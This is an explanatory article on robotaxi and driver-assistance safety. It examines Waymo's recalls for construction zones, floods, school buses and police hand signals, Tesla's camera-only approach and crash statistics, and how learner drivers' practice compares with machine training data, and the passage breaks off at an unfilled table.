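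The software may fail to detect the cones, misinterpret them (for example, by missing that they close the lane), or understand the scene correctly and choose the wrong action. Only the first is a failure of eyesight, so how much we can learn about machine perception from these incidents depends on where each failure began. The best evidence on causes is in the recall filings that Waymo sends to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, though they are short and Waymo writes them itself. Because Waymo owns every car, a recall here usually means a software update or a new limit on where the cars may go.

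### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first closures they are known to have missed were in Phoenix, where one car on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. The 2026 dates and the vehicle count come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

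Elliot Slade was riding through San Francisco with his fiancée that month when their car entered a construction zone. He told CBS News that there were signs and lights, that police were in the distance, and that the car sped up.

Waymo said that its software failed to recognise the construction zone and/or was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs. The software may not have detected them, or it may not have connected them with the ramp. The Bay Area entries were at least partly planning errors. If the planner gives a hazard ahead a large penalty and a closed lane a small one, it can choose a path through a gap in the cones even when the software has located every cone correctly.

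The June update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported the return in late July.

The problem came back in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break, in which Highway Patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before officers blocked that too.

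Waymo restricted the cars' freeway driving on November 6. Three days later, three more cars entered a construction zone marked with cones, and Waymo added restrictions on November 10 and 11, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets and on November 19 filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. As of November 30 it was still working on a permanent fix, and the interim remedy was to stay off freeways. To return to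 California's freeways, Waymo must show the state that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Until then it can test on them only with a specialist behind the wheel.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven autumn incidents, but this is weak evidence of safety. Even if the incidents were independent, eleven entries without a collision would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a collision chance of up to 24% per entry.

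The entries were also not independent. Twelve of the thirteen in spring happened on two days, and at least six of the eleven in autumn also fell on two days. Human drivers make different mistakes at different places, but every Waymo car runs much the same software, so a closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next. A road crew might see no robotaxis in its lane for months and then three in one shift. The crash comparisons use average rates, which hide this clustering.

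### A flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, places the flood in San Antonio. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty car had to be pulled from high water earlier that month, on April 4.

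This is the clearest example in Waymo's record of a car choosing the wrong action. Slowing down is a good response to most uncertain hazards because it gives the car more time to react and softens any impact. Deep water is an exception because a car can float or stall in it even at low speed. Stopping is also risky on a fast road, where someone may hit the car from behind.

A planner that is unsure how deep the water is should compare the expected losses from driving on and stopping. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, L the loss if the car drives into deep water, and S the loss from stopping. Stopping is better whenever pL is greater than S. As an invented example, suppose driving into deep water is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The car should then stop even if there is only a 1% chance that the water is too deep.

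p still depends on perception. Cameras and lidar measure the surface of the water but usually can't detect the road beneath. People usually can't see it either, but they can use other clues, such as a half-covered kerb, a stalled car or the memory that this dip floods every spring. The filing doesn't include the software's estimate of the depth, so part of the fault may lie in how the software interpreted the scene.

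As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars off fast roads when they might flood. This shrank the cars' operating domain but did not change what a car does when it meets deep water. That can work well if the forecasts and maps are good. But in May, after the change, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

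### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped or slowed for the bus, then drove on while its signals were still active.

The cause, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), was a conflict between two sensible behaviours, stopping for school buses and keeping out of their way. Waymo's software is designed to keep clear of priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way. The car had detected the bus and stopped correctly, but the software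 then misjudged what the bus was about to do and so ranked its options badly.

By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 cases. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student "was still in the road", according to the district's letter, which Michigan Public (2025) quotes. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets when children were travelling to and from school. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA's Tanya Topka asked whether the company had done so or planned to.

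Waymo had by then updated the software, between November 5 and 17, and in December it announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if the later incidents were concentrated in the winter. Citations also undercount incidents, since somebody has to see the car and report it.

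### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed a second recall on November 19 over how its cars behave at intersections where police direct traffic by hand. In May, one of its cars had recognised an officer's signal to stop at such an intersection and waited at the line. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors, and after they passed, the car drove into the intersection without permission and collided with another vehicle. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found its software did not reliably keep following an instruction when the person who gave it was out of sight.

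Waymo filed a crash report from Austin that probably describes the same event, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph, and an officer had directed the other car into the intersection. Nobody was hurt, but both cars needed towing.

In this failure, the software detected, interpreted and chose correctly but then lost the result, so the split between those three steps doesn't quite capture what went wrong. Tracking software commonly keeps predicting the position of a car or pedestrian for a short time after it is hidden. A hand signal has no position to predict, but it stays in force until an officer changes it, and a human driver remembers that without effort. Waymo finished updating its fleet on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

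This incident does appear in the crash statistics as one low-speed collision with no injuries, but a reader couldn't tell from that entry that the car had stopped obeying a police officer.

### The long tail and the curse of rarity

Developers usually explain such failures by the long tail of rare situations. Some invented numbers show why that tail takes so long to exhaust. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation and each occurs once per 100 million miles. A driver will then meet one about every 10,000 miles, or roughly once a year. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026. After that distance, the chance that a fleet has never met a particular kind is e^(−2.71), about 7%, so around 660 kinds will still be new to it. One of those 660 will occur about every 150,000 miles. Waymo's fleet drove about 550,000 miles a day in early 2026, so on these assumptions its cars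 would meet a new kind of situation three or four times a day.

Encountering a situation once is also not enough to learn it. Henry Liu, whose group at the University of Michigan ran the Autoware tests, and Shuo Feng called this problem the "curse of rarity" in a 2024 article in *Nature Communications*. Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, and they vary so much that one example is little help in handling the next.

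Rare hazards are hard to train a network on. Software adjusts the network a little after each batch of examples. Suppose that each example covers a mile, that a batch holds 10,000 examples, and that a certain hazard appears once in a million miles. About 99 batches in 100 will not contain the hazard. The remaining batch will usually contain a single case, so the adjustment depends heavily on incidental details of that case, such as the weather or the colour of a truck. The adjustments are right when averaged over enough batches, but each one is very noisy.

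The same arithmetic applies to testing. If a failure happens at a rate of p per mile, the typical relative error in measuring that rate over n miles is about 1/√(np). Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100 million miles for a failure that happens once every million miles. As the software improves and failures become rarer, measuring their rate takes more miles.

One remedy is to simulate rare events, as Liu's group did when it tested Autoware. Waymo can do the same with any hazard its engineers think of. Simulation helps much less with hazards nobody has imagined, or with dangerous combinations of two ordinary things.

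That last problem fits Waymo's record better than plain rarity does. Freeway construction is common, and school buses stop on American streets every school day. A shortage of examples can't explain why cars that had been waiting properly for school buses no longer did so after an update. The combinations were rare, such as a closed lane beside some other hazard, or a stopped bus that the prediction software took to be blocked. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of their parts, so engineers can test every behaviour separately and still miss how they interact.

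In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Carnegie Mellon safety specialist Phil Koopman argues that Waymo made quick fixes for school buses, floods and construction zones, kept driving, and then had more incidents each time. The autumn closures strengthen his case because they came after he wrote this, and after a full recall remedy. Koopman also asks whether the difficulty is a side effect of moving to end-to-end machine learning. Engineers can rewrite a rule that covers one situation, but retraining a network to handle it may change the network's behaviour in others. The school bus filing shows that a change in prediction caused trouble elsewhere, but it leaves unclear whether end-to-end training was involved, and conventional software has bugs of that kind too.

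### Help from remote staff

A Waymo car can request help from a person when its software is uncertain. On January 12, 2026, one was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. It sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Until then, the software had handled the situation well by stopping the car and requesting exactly the information it needed.

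Remote assistance can be cheap because cars seldom need it. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet has since grown by about half. Each agent can cover that many cars only if the cars need help at different times.

That condition did not hold during San Francisco's power cut of December 2025. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and robotaxis stopped in the streets. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person, and that a surge of requests delayed the answers. If each request takes half a minute, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars in a blackout each sent a request every two minutes, 500 would arrive each minute, and the queue would grow by 360 a minute until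 the cars stopped sending requests or the lights came back. The cars had detected the dark signals, but they stopped because the system relied on people for confirmation and there weren't enough of them to keep up with the requests.

Speed also limits what remote staff can do. A car at 65 mph covers about 290 metres during a ten-second exchange with them, so they can help a car that has stopped but can rarely prevent a mistake on a freeway. Waymo's June remedy let them do more to help after a car had entered a construction zone.

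More fundamentally, a car can request help only if its software detects a problem. The software in the cars that missed the ramp signs in Phoenix detected none. Remote assistance therefore covers only the long-tail cases that the software flags as uncertain, not those it misjudges with high confidence.

### Human drivers in the same places

People make these mistakes too. Five human drivers illegally passed the bus on East Oltorf Street that morning, four of them before the Waymo car did. The US National Weather Service says more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. There was no one inside Waymo's car in the April flood.

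A fair comparison would need the number of times per mile that people enter closed lanes or flooded roads. That rate is hard to find because police generally hear about these events only when someone crashes, gets stuck or drives past an officer. Waymo's rate is also uncertain because it depends on how many of the fleet's miles are on freeways. If a tenth of them are, the cars drove roughly 2.2 million freeway miles between October 1 and November 9 and entered closed lanes about once every 200,000 miles. Someone who drives 3,000 freeway miles a year would need more than 60 years to drive 200,000 miles. Waymo's cars could therefore be entering closed lanes about as often per mile as a person who does it once in a lifetime. Their rate would be two or three times higher if the freeway share were much smaller, and most people may never do it at all.

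The failure at the traffic break is harder to excuse by comparison with human drivers. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting a traffic break for the first time after moving to California. He didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind because he reasoned that a police officer swerving across the road with lights flashing didn't want to be passed. He needed no examples of traffic breaks to work that out, because he already knew what police officers do and why. One driver's memory doesn't show how often people respond correctly, though, and officers weave across every lane because they can't count on everyone to stay back.

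Better data on human drivers exist for school buses. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often people illegally pass stopped buses, then met on December 2, 2025, and still decided to recall the cars.

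## Tesla's camera-only cars and the argument from two human eyes

Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes despite carrying lidar and radar as well as cameras. Tesla's cars watch the road with cameras alone. The company began dropping radar in mid-2021, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the choice by pointing to people. "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets," he wrote in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be able to drive too. Spelled out, the argument runs:

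1. People drive using only their eyes.
2. Cameras capture everything that eyes capture.
3. Software can get as much out of camera images as the brain gets out of signals from the eyes.
4. Therefore, cameras with good enough software can drive as well as people.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is weaker than Musk's claim that cameras and neural networks are the "only way" to a general solution. People drive without lidar, so it may be unnecessary, but it could still be useful. The argument also gives no reason to expect better than human performance, since a perfect copy of a human driver would crash in fog and low sun as people do.

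### What drivers use besides their eyes

A car that relies on cameras doesn't need to hear or to feel motion as a person does, though both senses help human drivers. Drivers often hear a siren before they see the fire engine, and they feel through the seat when the tyres start to slide. But deaf people drive legally in most countries, and Teslas, like other modern cars, have motion sensors that detect much of what the inner ear detects.

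A movable head is harder to replace, because a driver can lean forward to see past a parked van or shift sideways until the roof pillar blocks the sun, and a fixed camera can't. But a Tesla's cameras cover all directions at once. So the claim that people drive with their eyes alone is close enough to true, and the argument depends mainly on the other two premises.

### The eye beside cameras, lidar and radar

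These are typical figures, and individual products vary widely.

| | Human eye | Forward car camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | 1/60 of a degree, only at the centre of gaze | 1/40 to 1/60 of a degree across the image | About 1/10 of a degree | 1 degree or coarser |
| Brightness range at one moment | About 10,000 to 1 | About 1,000,000 to 1 | Supplies its own light | Supplies its own radio waves |
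| Distance error at 50 metres | About 4 metres from stereo vision alone | Depends on the software | A few centimetres | Tens of centimetres |
| Low sun | Dazzled, but can squint or move | Can wash out | Slightly affected | Unaffected |
| Darkness | Needs headlights and time to adapt | Needs headlights; image gets noisy or blurred | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Fog and dust | Range shrinks | Range shrinks | Range shrinks | Barely affected |
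| Dirt and rain | Wipers keep the view clear | Dirt on the lens can hide much of the view | Dirt blocks pulses; rain returns false echoes | Passes through thin dirt; wet snow can block it |

Cameras do well on sharpness. In Tesla's older cars, the forward camera with the narrowest view spreads 1,280 pixels over about 35 degrees, or 37 pixels per degree. Most American states license drivers who can resolve the equivalent of 30 pixels per degree. Newer Tesla cameras have more than twice as many pixels horizontally.

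Having two eyes helps little with judging depth at driving distances. The brain estimates distance by comparing the two eyes' views, with an error of about Z²δ/b, where Z is the distance, b is the gap between the eyes (6.5 centimetres) and δ is the smallest difference in angle that the brain can detect, roughly 0.0001 radians. The error is about 15 centimetres at 10 metres but 15 metres at 100. People with one working eye can hold a driving licence in most places.

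Drivers rely on other cues for distant objects, such as familiar size and the rate at which an image grows. A car of width W at distance Z fills an angle θ of about W/Z. If the gap closes at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of Wv/Z². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives Z/v, the time until impact, without requiring the car's width or distance. If the car fills two degrees and its image grows by half a degree per second, impact is four seconds away. One camera can supply this information as well as an eye can.

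Eyes and cameras are more evenly matched on glare. On paper, a camera copes with a wider range of brightness than an eye does at any one moment, but low sun scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the glass, spreading haze over the dark parts of the image. Eyes have this problem too, though a driver can lower the visor. Dirt is also worse for a camera, because a fleck of mud on the lens may hide a whole car, while the same fleck on the windscreen is more than half a metre from the driver's eyes and hides very little. Tesla's forward cameras sit behind the wiped windscreen, but its rear camera does not.

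Lidar and radar have different weaknesses. Glare has little effect on either sensor, but fog impairs lidar, contrary to Jalopnik's argument that the conditions that trouble Tesla's cameras have little effect on lidar or radar. Fog droplets are about a hundredth of a millimetre across, larger than the wavelength of visible light or of a lidar pulse, and they scatter both. Radar waves are about four millimetres long and pass through fog with little loss, but they give a coarse view. One degree spans 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, about half the width of a lane, so radar may not show which lane a stopped car is in.

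The premise that cameras capture what eyes capture therefore holds fairly well in clear daylight and less well in glare or dirt.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Most of the evidence on cameras in poor visibility comes from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the driver assistance software in Tesla's customer cars. NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crashes. In March 2026 the agency widened the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian, and six more that might be related.

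When Tesla dropped radar, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

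Human drivers get dazzled too, but they know it at once and can slow down. Software can usually detect from an image that it is washed out, so failing to notice is at least partly a software fault. Tesla began improving the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla why, in 2024, it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

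The same letter demands everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the contents are not public and that the title, which seems to endorse radar, could be ironic or refer to one narrow scenario.

We cannot calculate a crash rate from nine crashes, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far FSD has driven in fog or glare. There may also be more crashes, since Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data kept it from identifying them consistently. The investigation shows that FSD has kept driving when its cameras could not see well enough, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions".

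Other failures have little to do with visibility. A separate NHTSA investigation began with 58 incidents, 14 of them crashes, in which cars using FSD broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so adding it would probably have prevented few of the red-light cases.

### Why supervised miles don't test the argument

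Tesla executives have said FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, Reuters found that the figure came from comparing FSD crashes in which an airbag went off with all American crashes, including minor ones. The comparison was also between fairly new Teslas and a much older national fleet.

Tesla's current published method is better. It estimates the national rate from crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, and it also compares FSD with Teslas driven manually, which removes most of the difference in vehicle age. But owners choose when to switch FSD on and can take over when the road gets difficult, and a crash they prevent by taking over isn't counted. The result measures how safely a person and FSD drive together, so even a perfect record would not show that the cameras and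 software could drive safely alone.

Crash reports can also mislead in the other direction. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe federal records that list Tesla's driver assistance as engaged but are too heavily redacted to show what happened. Knowing that the system was engaged is not enough to determine who was at fault. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a crash that killed a woman in her Texas home. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance system.

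### Tesla's driverless robotaxis

A better test is the robotaxi service, which began carrying passengers in Austin without a Tesla employee on board in January 2026. Tesla's October safety report, detailed in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), covers 3.11 million driverless miles up to October 18, about two thirds of them in Austin and the rest in five other cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that over the same distance human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with airbag deployments and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist.

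If those estimates are right, drivers who crashed at the human rate would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of driving 3.11 million miles without an injury crash, and about a 1 in 60 chance of doing so without an airbag crash. They would have a 59% chance of not hitting any pedestrian or cyclist, so the record of zero such collisions is almost no evidence of safer-than-human driving.

Tesla's injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It excludes one in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to hospital. If the human estimate of 9.1 includes crashes of that kind, the comparison is skewed in Tesla's favour. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a federal filing about a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas at 29 mph in September.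 A rider said they had sought medical care, but the injury is only alleged. Tesla's total would exclude the trip if an employee was on board.

Federal files contain 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis, with and without monitors. The median speed just before the crash was 1 mph, and none happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). That median includes robotaxis that were hit while stopped, so it doesn't measure how fast they usually drive. But Tesla keeps the service to slower surface streets within limited areas, where severe crashes are less likely.

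Critics have used these small collisions to make the opposite mistake from Tesla's. Boshouwers's *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* reports a calculation by the news site Electrek based on nine crashes in about 500,000 miles in 2025, when monitors were still on board. The calculation compared Tesla's reports, which include very minor contacts, with an estimate of human crashes, which are mostly known through the police. When Tesla released the descriptions of its first 17 robotaxi crashes, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them.

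*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to Tesla, counts 24 crashes of cars running without a monitor, with three a month in early summer, nine in August and six in September. Those counts don't support the title, because the fleet's mileage also rose steeply over the summer and many of the crashes were too slight for a human driver to report.

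Motorhead also found that a remote employee was driving in five of the 43 crashes. In January 2026, for instance, a remote operator hit a construction barrier at 9 mph, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*. In most of the five cases, the car had got stuck first. Waymo's remote staff only advise the car, except that they have a tool for moving a blocked vehicle at up to 2 mph. Waymo said in February that it had used this tool only in training. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators drive the cars remotely, so an unknown share of its driverless mileage was driven by people.

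For these reasons, Tesla's zero is hard to compare with Waymo's record. Waymo has driven 271.3 million driverless miles, 87 times Tesla's 3.11 million, and its record includes freeways and counts every injury crash, regardless of who caused it. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would average about two in 3.11 million miles, with about a one-in-eight chance of having none. Tesla's zero would therefore not be surprising whether its cars were safer than Waymo's, equally safe or considerably less safe.

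The total has since grown, but it is unclear by how much. On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say whether this included supervised miles. Tesla's online counter stood at about 3.64 million driverless miles on October 25, after growing by roughly 75,000 a day over the previous week. To reach 10 million by December 2, the fleet would have had to average more than twice that pace.

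For testing the argument from human eyes, the conditions in which the cars drove matter more than their total mileage. The October report lists 862,000 miles at night, which is a fair start, but only 113,000 in rain. At Tesla's own estimate of the human rate, human drivers would average a third of an injury crash over 113,000 miles. The report gives no mileage for fog or low sun. It shows that camera-only cars can drive city streets with no one on board, but it provides almost no test of the conditions that trouble cameras most.

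### Whether extra sensors help

Cameras are cheap enough that Tesla can put them in every car it sells and collect driving data from millions of customers, while Waymo has a few thousand specially equipped cars. But lidar units that once cost tens of thousands of dollars now sell for a few hundred, so using only cameras saves less money than it used to.

Musk also argued that radar had made Tesla's perception worse by adding more noise than information. For example, the software may mistake a radar echo from an overhead bridge for a stopped vehicle and brake unnecessarily. Suppose a camera's distance estimates are typically off by 1 metre and a radar's by 3, with independent errors. Averaging the two equally gives an error of about 1.6 metres, worse than the camera alone. Giving the camera 90% of the weight and the radar 10% reduces the error to 0.95 metres, slightly better than the camera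 alone. An extra sensor helps if the software weights it by its accuracy, and those weights have to change when the sun comes out or fog rolls in.

The case for extra sensors rests more on preventing rare, total failures than on improving average accuracy. If a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100, both will miss only one in 100,000, as long as their failures are unrelated. Glare can blind a camera without affecting a radar, but thick fog can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time. A car that brakes whenever either sensor detects something will miss fewer obstacles, but it will also brake for both sensors' false alarms unless its software can filter them out.

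Waymo's record is only weak evidence that extra sensors make cars safer. The evidence that Waymo's cars are safe is far stronger than the evidence for Tesla's, but the two also differ in maps, software, remote help and years of testing. Waymo's cars have also driven into closed lanes, which shows that sensors help little when the software ranks its options badly.

### Telling a sensor limit from a software limit

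Crash recordings would be the most direct evidence. Researchers could show people the raw camera footage from the seconds before impact and ask them to point out the hazard. If most people can find it, the information was in the images and the software failed to use it. If they can't, the camera was the limit. Researchers could then put an observer in the driver's seat under the same conditions to see whether human eyes could have done better.

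In April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of vision from glare, presumably because the network works from the sensor's raw readings before ordinary image processing discards detail. This could preserve faint contrast that processing would remove, but it could not recover light that fog had scattered before it reached the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether photon counting would have improved detection in each of the crashes.

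Another approach is to train two versions of the same software, one with only cameras and one with cameras and radar, and test both on the same foggy and sunlit scenes as the training data grows. If the camera-only version keeps catching up, better software can replace the missing sensor. If its error rate levels off well above the other's, more training won't close the gap.

NHTSA also asked how far away Tesla's system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would set the highest speed at which the car can stop in time. On a dry road, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 59 metres to stop from 65 mph. If fog cuts detection to 30 metres, the car must slow to about 46 mph. A person who sees just as far but takes a second to react must slow to about 34 mph. A camera-only car could therefore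 drive through fog more safely than a person at the same speed, but only if its software recognises the fog and slows down.

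## A learner driver's fifty hours against a fleet's millions of miles

A self-driving car's software needs far more practice than a human driver gets, whatever sensors the car has. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, has argued for years that this is because today's AI is missing something.

LeCun's figures vary. In O'Reilly's *Architects of Intelligence*, he said that a person can learn to drive in 15 hours "without crashing into anything", while a car using reinforcement learning would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it stopped doing so. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) raises the human figure to about 20 hours. In *Learning From Observation*, he put the machine's training time at hundreds of thousands of hours for imitation learning and millions for reinforcement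 learning.

In *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich in June, LeCun (2026) concluded that engineers can probably build a machine for any single task, including driving, if they spend enough on it, so a working robotaxi proves little about intelligence. For LeCun, intelligence is the ability to learn to drive in about 20 hours. He also concluded that current methods lack a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen after an action.

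LeCun also uses a simpler version of the argument. When Elon Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that fully self-driving cars did not exist yet, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy. The arrival of such cars would refute that reply but not the 20-hour argument, which concerns how much practice the machines needed.

### Counting the hours

Many American states require learners to do about 50 hours of supervised practice. At an average of 30 mph, that is 1,500 miles, and LeCun's figure of 20 hours is 600 miles.

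The best public figure for machines comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, excluding every mile the software had driven. That is about 9,000 times a learner's hours and 3,700 times the miles. The ratio for miles is smaller because the safety drivers averaged only 12.5 mph.

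The figure people quote more often, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, consists mostly of service miles. The software could already drive by then, so the figure doesn't measure how many miles it needed to learn to drive. Those miles do contribute something to later training. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a "Critic", a separate AI system that searches each week's road miles, and tens of billions of simulated ones, for poor driving.

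| Experience | Hours | Miles | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, LeCun's figure | 20 | 600 | Practice |
| Learner, supervised practice | 50 | 1,500 | Practice |
| Waymo's 2025 study | 447,000 | 5.6 million | Human driving to imitate |
| Waymo's driverless service to June 2026 | Not published | 271.3 million | Mostly carrying passengers |
| Waymo's simulations | Not published | Tens of billions | Training and testing |

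Waymo doesn't publish how much driving its current software trained on, so the true ratio could be well above 9,000. But every car can run a copy of the same trained network. Dividing 447,000 hours among the 4,488 driverless vehicles in Waymo's November recall gives about 100 hours per car, only twice what each teenager has to drive. Poor data efficiency is therefore a smaller obstacle for driving than for tasks that nobody has recorded on this scale, including most of what people do with their hands.

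### What the teenager already knows

By the first driving lesson, a 16-year-old has spent some 80,000 waking hours seeing and moving, with a brain that evolution shaped for both. LeCun's slides for an April version of *World Models* (2026) give a figure of 16,000 waking hours by the age of four, and another twelve years at 14 or 15 hours a day add the rest. If all those hours count as training, Waymo's models had less than six times as much training as the teenager.

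That comparison is too generous to the machine, since few of those hours had anything to do with roads. But the teenager can already read signs, knows that a child behind a van still exists, and has spent years in the passenger seat. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some models only on the movements of the vehicles and people around the Waymo car, then tested them on the car's own movements. Ten miles of observed driving were worth two to three miles of demonstrated driving. Someone who rides in a car for half an hour a day over ten years is present for about 1,800 hours of driving. At the same ratio, that would equal 370 to 550 hours at the wheel, many times the fifty hours of supervised practice. Nobody knows whether the ratio applies to people, and the models had precise tracks of every vehicle, while children in cars often don't watch the road.

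LeCun does not deny any of this. In Zurich he described how babies learn, mostly by watching, that the world is three-dimensional, and how at around nine months they come to expect unsupported objects to fall. He wants machines to acquire the same kind of background first, so that they then need few lessons. The 20 hours therefore measures how much practice a person needs on top of an existing understanding of the world. It is a poor guide to how fast a learner without that understanding could pick up driving, and most networks in the comparison start with almost none. A fairer comparison would be between the teenager and a machine that had first learned from years of ordinary video and then got 20 hours at the wheel.

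### New drivers' crashes

The claim that people learn "without crashing into anything" is roughly true only while someone sits beside them. According to *Learning to Drive Safely*, crash rates are low during the learner period and highest just after licensing, then fall quickly for about six months and more slowly after that. A learner with a parent in the passenger seat is much like Tesla's supervised software, since in both cases the low crash rate is the combined result of the driver and the supervisor.

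*Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* gives crashes per 1,000 newly licensed drivers. The last two columns follow from its totals.

| Age at licensing | First 2 months | First 12 months | Per month, months 1–2 | Per month, months 3–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
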